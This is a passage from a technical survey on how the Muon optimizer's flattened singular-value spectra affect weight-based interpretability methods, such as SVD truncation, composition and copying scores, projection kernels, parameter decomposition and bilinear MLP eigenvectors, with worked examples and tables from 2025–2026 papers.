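Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, start from a linear network with two weight matrices in a row. Training has to make their product match a target matrix with singular values $s_k$. If the weights start very small, each singular value $\sigma_k$ of the product follows

$$\frac{d\sigma_k}{dt}=2\sigma_k\,(s_k-\sigma_k)$$

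under gradient descent with tiny steps. Growth is proportional to the current size, so a small $\sigma_k$ stays small for a time that scales with $1/s_k$. The strongest direction emerges first and the others follow one by one.

To make the mathematics tractable, the paper replaces Muon with spectral gradient descent, which has no momentum and computes the polar factor exactly. Both weight matrices then grow at a constant rate along every unfinished direction, and the product follows

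$$\sigma_k=\min(t^2,\,s_k).$$

All directions grow together, and the weakest finish growing first. Both formulas assume that the weights line up with the target's singular directions from the start.

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, saw similar growth in real fine-tuning. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices of RoBERTa-Base and LLaMA-3.2-1B. Under Muon, the eight singular values of the adapter product $AB$ rose almost in parallel, and its effective rank stayed close to 8 in every layer. Under AdamW, the pattern varied between matrices, and the larger values sometimes grew faster. Muon flattens the updates of $A$ and $B$ separately, and the spectrum of the product depends on how the two align, so uniform growth isn't automatic.

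They then proved that the singular values grow at nearly equal rates in a simplified problem, where $AB$ has to match a fixed target matrix and the weights start small. Their simulation used a target with singular values 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7. Putting these values into the spectral descent formula gives the following.

| Time $t$ | Singular values of the product |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
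| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.7 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 3, 1.5, 0.7 |
| 3 | 8, 5, 3, 1.5, 0.7 |

The gap below the top singular value opens only when $t^2$ passes 5, after the other four directions have finished growing. Until then, the top direction is arbitrary, whereas under gradient descent it would be the first to stand out. In this model, a flat spectrum is therefore a stage of training, and the final matrix has the same well-separated directions with either optimizer. The adapters whose spectra stayed flat until the end of fine-tuning may have stopped at that stage, or their ideal singular values may have been nearly equal.

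Muon also has more freedom to shape newly initialized matrices than pretrained ones. Qu and colleagues suggest this is one reason LoRA limits the damage when Muon fine-tunes a model pretrained with Adam. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights, so Muon trains only the adapter. In full fine-tuning, Muon changes the Adam-trained weights directly and can disrupt what they store.

### When many matrices fit the data

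*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) studies regression problems $XW=Y$ with too few measurements. Infinitely many matrices $W$ fit perfectly, so the optimizer can affect the final spectrum, which it cannot do when the target is fixed. An AI system wrote the paper, except for a section in which the three researchers describe the process. They report that they inspected the theorems and experimental logs themselves, and they ask for outside scrutiny.

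Their main theorem concerns a matrix that already fits the data and moves according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\eta\,P_\perp UV^\top .$$

Here $UV^\top$ is the polar factor of $W$ itself, and the projection $P_\perp$ removes the part of the step that would spoil the fit. Each singular value then shrinks at its own rate:

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\alpha_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\|P_\perp u_i\|^2 .$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the direction $u_i$ the measurements leave free. Whether the spectrum flattens depends on these coefficients. For example, suppose the singular values are 3, 1.2 and 1. If all three directions are free, a total movement of 0.5 lowers each value by 0.5, to 2.5, 0.7 and 0.5, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest rises from 3 to 5. If only the top direction is free, the values become 2.5, 1.2 and 1, and the ratio falls to 2.5.

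The theorem requires distinct singular values and a constant rank of at least 3. It also uses the polar factor of the weights, whereas Muon uses the polar factor of the momentum. Beneventano and colleagues bound the difference between the two, but only for a limited time.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorem doesn't explain Muon's behaviour in their experiments. For a matrix of full rank, $UV^\top$ is also the gradient of the sum of the singular values. The flow in the theorem is therefore gradient descent on that sum among all perfect fits, which is a standard way to find low-rank solutions. But when they ran Muon on ten small random problems of a related type, the sum ended between 1.29 and 2.02 times the smallest possible. These runs are reasonable evidence that Muon favours flatter solutions when several solutions fit the data, whereas the theorem's flow heads towards low-rank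 ones.

### The same function from more heads

For attention, Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a model without the softmax, on a task called in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule, followed by a new input whose output the model has to predict. Each head has one key vector $k_i$, one query vector $q_i$ and a single number $v_i$ as its value. The prediction depends on the weights only through the sum of the heads' contributions,

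$$Q^\top VK=\sum_i v_i\,q_i k_i^\top .$$

With long prompts, training drives the singular value of this attention product along direction $j$ to $1/\lambda_j$, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the inputs along that direction.

Under gradient descent, head $j$ stays near zero for a time of about $1/(\lambda_j^2\epsilon_j)$, where $\epsilon_j$ is its initial size, and then grows quickly. Under spectral descent, all singular values of the product that have not yet reached their final values equal $t^3$ at time $t$. If the variances $\lambda_j$ are 4 and 1 and the heads start at the same size, the second head stays near zero 16 times as long as the first under gradient descent. Under spectral descent, the two singular values reach their final values at times 0.63 and 1. Both optimizers end with singular values 0.25 and 1, so they reach the same function.

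The proof assumes as many heads as input dimensions, with each head aligned to one direction at the start. A simulation with 20 heads and two-dimensional inputs relaxed both assumptions. Gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task required, while spectral descent activated all 20. According to the paper, Muon makes each head's key and query vectors grow along every input direction at once, whereas gradient descent aligns them with one.

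A small calculation illustrates the consequence for weight-based interpretability. Let one head have key and query vectors (1, 2), let another have (1, −2), and let both values be 1. Their contributions add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-2&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular directions of the summed QK circuits are the two axes, with well-separated singular values of 8 and 2. But each head's direction lies 27° from the nearest axis, so decomposing the heads one at a time would give mixtures of the two axes. Gradient descent instead finds a solution in which each axis has its own head. The shared directions would be harder to recover with softmax attention, because researchers can't simply add the QK circuits of several heads.

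### Tasks where the learned function differs

The same paper reports cases in which the optimizer changes what the network computes. In a routing task, a linear network maps four numbers to four output vectors. There are seven input sources, each with its own encoding, and seven output channels, all sharing one 64 × 64 hidden matrix. Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. Networks trained with SGD and with spectral descent fitted these 14 equally well, but the SGD networks also gave correct outputs for the other 35, while the spectral descent networks did poorly on them.

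The hidden matrix had a rank of about 4, the dimension of the underlying task, under SGD and a much higher effective rank under spectral descent. Dragutinović and colleagues give the plausible explanation that, under gradient descent, a pathway that serves many combinations receives a proportionally larger gradient, so the shared solution grows fastest. Orthogonalization removes that advantage. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the same property helps Muon learn rare facts, because the model no longer has to learn the common ones first.

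In one experiment, two-layer attention-only transformers with two heads per layer were trained with SGD or Muon to predict the next number in cyclic sequences of the numbers 1 to 8. A sequence with skip 2 might run 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, and one with skip −1 runs backwards. The training sequences had skips 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When tested on the unseen skip −2, the SGD model did nearly as well as it did on skip 2, while the Muon model did badly. The SGD model's weights were close to low-rank, and one head contributed more than the other, whereas the Muon model used its heads more equally.

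A head that always attends seven positions back from the current token could copy the next number for every skip, because each sequence returns to its starting number after eight steps. The evidence consists of losses and plots of the final weights, which don't establish whether the SGD model uses this mechanism or another.

The result is also fragile, as the paper's additional runs make clear.

| Set-up | SGD on the unseen skip | Muon on the unseen skip |
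|---|---|---|
| Original | Succeeds | Fails |
| Skip −1 held out instead of −2 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Three or four heads per layer | Succeeds | Fails |
| Cross-entropy loss instead of squared error | Fails, and the loss eventually explodes | Fails |
| Layer normalization added | Fails | Fails |
| MLPs added | Fails | Fails |
| Head dimension 8 or 4 instead of 12 | Fails | Not reported |
| Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 | Not reported | Fails |

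Language models use cross-entropy, normalization and MLPs, and any one of these was enough to make SGD fail on the skip task. Adam and AdamW failed in the original set-up too. The task therefore distinguishes SGD from the other optimizers and gives no reason to expect Muon-trained language models to generalize worse than Adam-trained ones.

The explanation is also uncertain. Dragutinović and colleagues suspect that Muon learns related skips in separate heads, but Muon also failed when each layer had only one head. In support of their explanation, AdamW learned the unseen skip when they gradually switched on heads and rows of the weight matrices, although success depended heavily on the learning rate. They could not combine this schedule with Muon because of its orthogonalization.

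An image experiment separates the information a network contains from the information it uses. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. On images where the two disagreed, the final SGD network mostly followed the digit and the final Muon network mostly followed the pixel. But a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the last hidden layer, could read out both features perfectly in either network. The choice of optimizer therefore changed how strongly the output depended on each feature. When the pixel was made brighter, the Muon network instead handled the misleading cue better than the SGD network.

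### Removable layers under Adam and Muon

In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with Adam, the most important baseline for language models. They studied a method that repeatedly deletes the layer of a trained transformer whose removal most improves validation loss, stopping when no removal helps. They suspected that Adam might make layers redundant because it adjusts every weight separately, and that Muon's coordinated updates might prevent this.

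The experiments used a 12-layer transformer trained on in-context regression with each optimizer. The training functions had coefficients between −1 and 1, and the test functions had a wider range. A loss ratio below 1 means the shortened model did better than the full one.

| Test range of coefficients | Layers removed, Adam | Loss ratio, Adam | Layers removed, Muon | Loss ratio, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
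| ±1 (as in training) | None | 1.00 | None | 1.00 |
| ±2 | 11 | 0.85 | 6, 8, 9, 12 | 1.02 |
| ±3 | 7, 10, 11 | 0.80 | 6, 8, 9, 12 | 0.82 |
| ±5 | 6, 10, 11, 12 | 0.86 | 6, 8, 9, 12 | 0.84 |
| ±10 | 6, 10, 11, 12 | 0.93 | 6, 8, 9, 12 | 0.91 |

Once the test functions left the training range, removable layers appeared under both optimizers, mostly in different places. Which optimizer's removable layers come later varies between tests. In the table above, the layers specific to Adam come later than those specific to Muon, but in another set of tests, Sharma and colleagues found Adam's removable layers in the early and middle parts of the network and Muon's in the middle and late parts. Two Adam runs with different seeds might differ as much, but the comparison doesn't test this.

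Adam's loss on the training range was about 22 times lower than Muon's (0.000008 against 0.000174). The runs differed only in the optimizer, so Muon may have needed other settings. The experiment is evidence against the idea that Adam's entrywise updates cause redundant layers. It provides little evidence about singular directions, because deleting a layer removes all of them at once.

### The missing direct test

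A direct test would apply one weight-based method to two models that differ only in their optimizer, Muon or Adam. Two arXiv searches for papers since June 2025 found no such study. One was for sparse autoencoders trained on matched Muon and Adam models, and the other was for comparisons of features and mechanisms under Muon and AdamW. Neither returned an SVD reading, a circuit analysis or a sparse autoencoder applied to a matched pair. Such a test may still exist, because the searches did not target SVD readings specifically and left out blogs and forums, where interpretability researchers often publish first.

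The closest match was *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026). According to its title, the comparison favours Muon. But features can be robust and transfer well whether or not they correspond to singular directions of the weights, so this kind of result can't replace a direct test of whether they do.

The matched checkpoints from Ndubuaku and colleagues have nearly equal losses, so they would suit a direct test. Researchers could start with a behaviour whose mechanism is known, such as induction heads continuing repeated sequences, and count how many heads, and then how many singular directions, they have to remove before the behaviour disappears. If the Muon model continues the same sequences equally well but more heads or directions have to be removed to stop it, Muon has spread the mechanism out. If the two models succeed on different sequences, they have learned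 different computations. Training several seeds per optimizer would show how much of either difference comes from the seed alone.

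## Which weight-based methods need to change

No one has yet applied weight-based methods to a matched pair of models, one trained with Muon and one without, so the best way to predict how well a method will work on a Muon-trained model is to look at how it uses the singular values. Methods that rank directions by singular value fail when the values are equal, because the ranking is then arbitrary. A flat spectrum matters little for methods that use only the subspaces a head reads from and writes to. Methods that remove parts of the weights and measure the effect don't need the SVD.

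### Keeping and ranking the top directions

Many weight-based methods keep only the top $k$ singular directions of a matrix. This assumes that those directions hold most of the energy and that the cut below them is well defined. Truncating the SVD always gives a closest rank-$k$ matrix, but that matrix is unique only when $\sigma_k > \sigma_{k+1}$. If the cut falls inside a group of equal singular values, infinitely many truncations are equally close. In a head with 64 equal singular values, the top ten directions hold 16% of the energy, and so do any other ten orthogonal directions in the same subspace.

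Suppose a 128-dimensional head has singular values 10, 9 and 8 and another 125 close to 1. Its top three directions hold 66% of the energy, and the gap of 7 below them makes their span very stable. Keeping ten directions adds seven from the bulk, which raises the share of energy only to 68%, and the word lists for those seven could look quite different after a few more training steps. The fix is to cut at a wide gap and treat everything below it as one block. Removing the whole block then tests whether the remaining 34% of the energy matters.

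Ranking directions by singular value needs gaps between all neighbouring values, so it fails before truncation does. It was already a poor guide in GPT-2 small, where the direction for names in one head came 28th. Ranking by measured effect avoids the problem but requires an intervention for every direction. A cheaper option is to rank by how much the head's output varies along each direction on real text, which is

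$$\sigma_i\sqrt{v_i^\top C\,v_i},$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Because the covariance leaves out the mean, a direction that writes nearly the same amount for every token, like the top one in head 11.7, gets a low rank. The formula still takes the SVD's directions as given, however, and these are arbitrary when the singular values are equal.

### Comparing two models

Rank comparisons between models need the matched reference runs described earlier. Comparing singular directions also requires accounting for coordinates, because two training runs may use different ones for the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream preserves the model's behaviour and the singular values of its circuits but changes every singular direction.

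McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m that differ only in their random seed. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model's activations reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models using one batch of text, the share of variance the autoencoder explained came within 0.025 of its share on its own model. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. But McCann also reports that the autoencoders' output directions match across seeds with an average cosine above 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly random rotation, so the size of the effect needs independent confirmation.

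To make the correction, let the columns of $X_A$ and $X_M$ hold the activations of the Adam-trained and Muon-trained models on the same tokens. The best rotation from the first model to the second is the polar factor of $X_MX_A^\top$, which Muon also computes for its momentum. This rotation is applied to the Adam model's singular directions before they are compared with the Muon model's. Without it, two models with identical mechanisms could have directions with cosines of about 0.04, which is typical of unrelated vectors in a 512-dimensional stream. Angles between two heads of the same model don't need the correction.

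### Composition scores

To show how the Composition Score of Elhage and colleagues depends on the spectrum, Yamagiwa and colleagues expand its square in terms of singular directions. Let $u_j$ be the output directions of the earlier head and $v'_i$ the input directions of the later one, and let $p_j$ and $p'_i$ be the shares of energy that these directions hold. Then

$$\text{CS}^2=\sum_{i,j}p'_i\,p_j\,(v'_i\cdot u_j)^2 .$$

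The score is an average overlap, weighted by energy. If both circuits come from orthonormal factors, every share equals $1/h$, and the score can't exceed $1/\sqrt h$. With 128-dimensional heads in a 4,096-dimensional stream, the maximum is 0.088, and two unrelated heads score about 0.016. A threshold of 0.1 carried over from another model would reject every pair, even one where the second head reads exactly the subspace the first writes to.

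The score can also change even if the subspaces stay the same. Suppose the later head reads the first two axes with equal strength, and the earlier head writes to the first and third axes.

| Strength of the earlier head on axes 1 and 3 | Composition Score | Sum of squared cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.22 | 1 |

The heads share one direction in all three rows. If Muon equalizes the two strengths, the score drops from 0.67 to 0.50 if the shared direction was the stronger one, or rises from 0.22 to 0.50 if it was the weaker one. A difference in composition scores between an Adam and a Muon model therefore doesn't show that the heads connect differently. Dividing each score by its value for random subspaces corrects the scale, but the score still weights directions by their strength.

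The score has another weakness under any optimizer. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that its numerator, the norm of the product of the two circuits, measures the typical output for inputs that vary equally in all directions. Real inputs vary more in some directions than others, so the score partly describes inputs that the model never receives.

### Copying scores

Elhage and colleagues also asked whether a head copies, meaning that it raises the scores of the tokens it attends to. They took the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the table $W_UW_OW_VW_E$, which maps attended tokens to output scores, and summarized them as

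$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|}.$$

The result is 1 when all nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 when they are all negative. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator.

Without the embedding matrices, the nonzero eigenvalues of $W_OW_V$ are those of the much smaller $h\times h$ matrix $W_VW_O$. If the factors are orthonormal and the head writes to the same subspace it reads from, $W_VW_O$ is orthogonal and all its eigenvalues have magnitude 1. The copying score is then the average cosine between an input in that subspace and the head's output for it.

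In two dimensions, a head that turns its input by an angle $\varphi$ has a copying score of $\cos\varphi$. A head that returns its input unchanged scores 1, one that turns it by 60° scores 0.5, and one that reverses it scores −1. The copying score distinguishes these three heads, but their singular values don't, because all of them are 1.

Flatness does cause a problem when a head reads and writes in orthogonal subspaces. All the eigenvalues are then zero, so the score is zero divided by zero, and software may return any number between −1 and 1. Reports of the score should therefore include the sizes of the eigenvalues.

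The other difficulty is that many small eigenvalues can dilute the score. Suppose a 128-dimensional head copies along two directions with eigenvalue 20, and its other eigenvalues split evenly between 1 and −1. Its score is 40/166, or 0.24. If the two copying eigenvalues are 10 instead, the score falls to 0.14, even though the head copies along the same directions. For two random subspaces, the score is typically about 0.01 in magnitude, so 0.14 would still be clear evidence of copying. In the complete score, the embedding and unembedding matrices also weight the directions, and most Muon recipes train those matrices with Adam.

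### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues remove the singular values from the comparison of heads altogether. Let $W$ be a head's output matrix, or the transpose of its query, key or value matrix, so that its columns span the relevant subspace. The projection onto that subspace is

$$P=W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top ,$$

and the projection kernel of two heads is

$$\text{PK}=\operatorname{tr}(PP')=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

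where $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. It runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to $h$ for identical ones. Multiplying $W$ by any invertible $h\times h$ matrix leaves $P$ unchanged, so the kernel doesn't depend on how training has divided a circuit's strength between its factors.

For random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional stream, they derive an approximately normal distribution with mean $h^2/d$ and standard deviation

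$$\frac{\sqrt2\,h\,(d-h)}{d\sqrt{(d-1)(d+2)}} .$$

For two random heads in GPT-2 small, this gives a mean kernel of 5.33 with a standard deviation of 0.11. If the heads share one direction exactly but are otherwise random, their kernel rises to about 6.2, nearly eight standard deviations above the mean. The kernel can therefore detect a single shared channel even when every singular value is equal. Real subspaces aren't random in this sense, though. Even the pairing of weight types closest to the theory had a noticeably different spread, and the researchers warn against treating the formula as a significance test.

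Their main test used 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which had known roles, mostly in the indirect object task. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by similarity and checked whether the known heads came near the top. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over connections into queries, keys and values. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly 0.25 in GPT-2 small.

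| Model | Projection kernel | Composition Score | Best of three other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.356 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.222 |

The Composition Score did barely better than chance in GPT-2 small. The kernel's lead over the other measures was modest, and for connections into values it did clearly worse than a general measure of matrix similarity (0.289 against 0.428). The kernel did help the researchers discover that many strong connections in GPT-2 small ran through head 4.7. They then confirmed that this head attends almost entirely to the current token.

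The two scores agreed well over all pairs, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among the pairs that either score placed in its top 3%, the correlation fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. If the factors were orthonormal, the correlation would be exactly 1, so the agreement between the two rankings in a Muon-trained model would show how flat its heads are.

The kernel has the opposite weakness to the Composition Score. It gives a direction that the head barely uses the same weight as the strongest one, so it suits heads with flat spectra better than heads with concentrated ones. It also assumes that each head has its own four matrices. When heads share keys and values, many pairs get the same score. The method may not apply directly to multi-latent attention, which GLM-5 uses. All three models it was tested on came out before Muon.

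### Weighting the decomposition by real inputs

Subspace methods describe a whole head at once. To separate directions inside a flat head, one needs information from outside the weights, and the inputs are the obvious source. The activation-weighted SVD decomposes $WC^{1/2}$ in place of $W$, where $C$ is again the covariance of the inputs. Because

$$(WC^{1/2})(WC^{1/2})^\top=WCW^\top$$

is the covariance of the outputs, the resulting output directions are those along which the layer's output varies most, and the singular values are the standard deviations along them.

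Take a matrix that rotates its input by 90°, and inputs whose variance is 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1):

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both singular values of $W$ are 1, so its singular directions are arbitrary. The weighted matrix is

$$WC^{1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

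with singular values 3 and 1. Its top output direction is (−1, 1), the rotated image of the direction in which the inputs vary most. The gap of 2 also makes it stable. If $W$ changes by 0.05, the weighted matrix changes by at most 0.15, and Wedin's theorem limits the turn of the top direction to about 7°. To find out how strongly an input excites an output direction $u_i$, one takes its dot product with $W^\top u_i$.

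A QK circuit has two kinds of input, so it needs a covariance on each side:

$$C_d^{1/2}\,W_Q^\top W_K\,C_s^{1/2},$$

where $C_d$ describes the attending tokens and $C_s$ the attended ones. With rotary embeddings, the position-dependent rotation has to be included as well.

The drawback is that the result depends on the text sample as well as the weights. A different sample gives a different covariance and possibly different directions. For a perfectly orthogonal matrix, the method adds no information beyond what is in the activations. A direction with a large variance may also have no influence on the prediction.

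Developers have used this kind of weighting to compress Muon-trained models. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SVD-LLM, which weights each matrix by the full second-moment matrix of its inputs, and ASVD, which only rescales individual input coordinates. SVD-LLM did far less damage to the Muon-trained Llama3-1.8B than ASVD did. This fits the idea that the correlations between input coordinates matter, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

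### Decomposing parameters by causal use

Weighting a matrix by the covariance of its inputs can't separate directions in which the inputs vary equally. Suppose a layer's matrix is the 2 × 2 identity and each input is plus or minus the unit vector along one of the two axes, with all four equally common. The inputs have the same variance in every direction, so the weighting doesn't favor any way of splitting the matrix. But the natural split is along the axes, because each input then needs only one piece. If the matrix is split along the two diagonals, each input needs both, because removing either piece shrinks the output and turns it by 45°.

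Parameter decomposition tries to split a model's weights into components so that each input needs as few of them as possible. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Braun and colleagues, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It looks for simple components that add up to the model's weights, each a full set of weights for the whole network. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, and it keeps a number of them that the researcher fixes in advance.

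*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a replacement for that version, in which every component takes as much memory as the original model. The earlier method also finds the right answer only in a narrow range of settings, and it relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to causal importance.

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, possibly more of them than the rank of the matrix.
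2. Train a small network to predict, for each input and each piece, an importance $g$ between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between $g$ and 1 and run the model with the altered weights.
4. Adjust the pieces and the predictor so that the output stays close to the original, while a penalty pushes all the importances towards zero.

A piece with importance 0 must be removable entirely, partly or in any combination with other unimportant pieces. This is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces at once, when their effects might cancel. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including two that the attribution-based version could hardly handle.

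Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides random multipliers, they used multipliers chosen by an adversary to do the most damage. They also penalized pieces that are important on many inputs, to keep one piece from combining unrelated functions. They decomposed 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 stayed in use and an average of 205 were needed per token.

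Three features of this approach suit Muon-trained weights. First, its objective contains no singular values, so equal singular values don't make the answer arbitrary. Second, although a circuit can be split between its factors in different ways, the pieces change along with the split, and removing one has the same effect as before. Third, the pieces of the query matrix can span several heads, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention pieces typically do. If Muon spreads a function over more heads, as it did in the simulation of Dragutinović and colleagues, this method could keep the function together, while a method that decomposes one head at a time would split it up.

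The decomposition is still some way from a faithful account of the model. With only the pieces predicted to be important, the validation loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The adversary could also break the decomposition by searching for harmful multipliers. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, since an adversary with enough freedom can exploit harmless interference between unrelated mechanisms, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

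The compute required is another obstacle. The decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the model, and each step took more compute than a training step because it included the adversary and a large predictor network. Six settings also usually need new values for each new model.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their main model with Adam, so their results don't show how many pieces a decomposition of a Muon-trained model would need. The number could be higher if Muon's solutions share less between related inputs, as the small routing experiment suggested. The comparison is feasible because the 24-million-parameter models of Ndubuaku and colleagues are smaller than Bushnaq's main model and come in matched versions. It would have to hold the reconstruction loss fixed, because a less accurate decomposition needs fewer pieces.

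### Eigenvectors of bilinear MLPs

Bilinear MLPs solve a different problem, the non-linear function that prevents researchers from summarizing an MLP in one matrix. Each hidden unit of a bilinear MLP multiplies two linear readings of the input, $(w_k\cdot x)(g_k\cdot x)$, with no other non-linearity. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, use this to rewrite the layer exactly. Choose an output direction, for example the one that raises the score of a certain class, and let $a_k$ be the weight it gives to unit $k$. The output along that direction is

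$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_k a_k\,(w_kg_k^\top+g_kw_k^\top),$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $e_i$ are the eigenvalues and orthonormal eigenvectors of $Q$. Each eigenvector contributes separately, so one can examine them one by one.

$Q$ can have unequal eigenvalues even when the weight matrices are flat. If $w_k=g_k$ and these rows are orthonormal, the nonzero eigenvalues of $Q$ are the weights $a_k$. A layer with two units and weights 3 and 0.5 then has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5, although both of its input matrices have only singular values of 1. The eigenvectors are arbitrary only when an output direction gives several units equal weight. Muon could still make the eigenvalues more even by changing the weights $a_k$, since the output matrix is also flatter.

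The method works well on small image classifiers. In the 2024 experiments with handwritten digits, keeping only the top ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the top eigenvectors of models from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. They also solved a published puzzle that asked how a classifier assigned its labels. After retraining the classifier with a bilinear layer, they could read the rule from a single eigenvector, which showed that the labels depended on similarity to one image. In a small language model, they traced a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

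These low-rank spectra depend on how the models were trained. Adding noise to the inputs made the spectrum more concentrated and the eigenvectors easier to interpret. In the 2024 experiments, noise and weight decay together gave clearer features at the same accuracy as no regularization. Like regularization, the optimizer could affect which of many equally good weight settings training reaches. A matched run with Muon would show whether a handful of eigenvectors is still enough.

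The larger limitation is that most current models use gated MLPs, which pass one of their two linear projections of the input through a non-linear function. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers reach the same loss for the same training time and a marginally worse loss for the same amount of data. The 2024 paper also describes fine-tuning TinyLlama-1.1B into a bilinear version, but the result is a modified model whose eigenvectors might not describe the original.

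### Exposure by method

| Method | Effect of a flat spectrum | Repair | Models in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the top $k$ directions | Arbitrary cut, little energy kept | Cut at a wide gap and treat the rest as a block | Muon-trained models, for compression only |
| Ranking by singular value | No meaningful order | Rank by effect or by variation on real text | Models from before Muon |
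| Comparing rank across models | Differences follow the optimizer | Matched reference run | Muon-trained models |
| Composition Score | Can't exceed $1/\sqrt h$ | Random baseline or projection kernel | Models from before Muon |
| Copying score | Still informative, but lower for a few strong copying directions | Report the eigenvalues as well | Models from before Muon |
| Projection kernel | None | None needed | Models from before Muon |
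| Activation-weighted SVD | Directions separate only if inputs vary unequally | Check several text samples | Muon-trained models, for compression only |
| Parameter decomposition | No direct effect | Compare the number of pieces in matched runs | Toy models and a language model trained with Adam |
| Bilinear eigenvectors | Depends on the output direction | Recheck how many eigenvectors are enough | Small models, with no known Muon run |

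### If the weights stay far from flat

The measured singular value spectra are far from flat. In the small matched models, the top direction of the query and key matrices stood out only 1.4 to 1.7 times less under Muon than under AdamW. On this view, researchers can keep their tools and recalibrate thresholds, baselines and the number of directions they inspect. The gaps between singular values were not wide throughout the spectrum before Muon either, and the QK directions at ranks 28 and 31 in GPT-2 small were probably already fragile under its original optimizer.

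This is the more likely outcome for the few strongest directions. It is less certain for attention circuits, because the measurements cover individual stored matrices and a circuit is the product of two. If the top directions of the query and key matrices line up inside the head, the factors by which they exceed the bulk multiply, so a reduction by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 in each matrix becomes a reduction by a factor of 2 to 2.9 in the QK circuit. A direction that stood out by a factor of ten under AdamW might stand out by a factor of three to five under Muon, which is still visible but much closer to the bulk.

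Comparing a head's circuit at two late checkpoints shows which of its singular directions are stable enough to interpret individually. Let $D$ be the largest singular value of the difference between the two circuits. If $D$ is 0.05 and the gap below the top singular value is 0.44, Wedin's theorem limits the top direction's rotation to about 10°, so a reading from one checkpoint also holds for the other. If the gaps further down are 0.03, the theorem gives no useful bound on those individual directions, and they are better interpreted together as a block. The check takes a few SVDs per head. It measures only stability, so a stable direction may still be unimportant to the model.

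Another response is to change the optimizer so that the weights again concentrate in fewer singular directions, which usually lowers performance somewhat. NuMuon and the version of Muon that flattens only the strongest directions of the momentum both produced weights of lower rank than Muon did, but the resulting models predicted text less well. The pretraining results for Muon^p were mixed.

Training only the query and key matrices with Adam looks like the compromise that hurts performance least. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, it barely raised the loss, although the choice of optimizer clearly affects the spectra of these matrices. But none of these variants has been shown to make the weights easier to interpret. NuMuon, for example, gives equal strength to the directions it keeps, so it can lower the rank of the weights without creating gaps between the top singular values.
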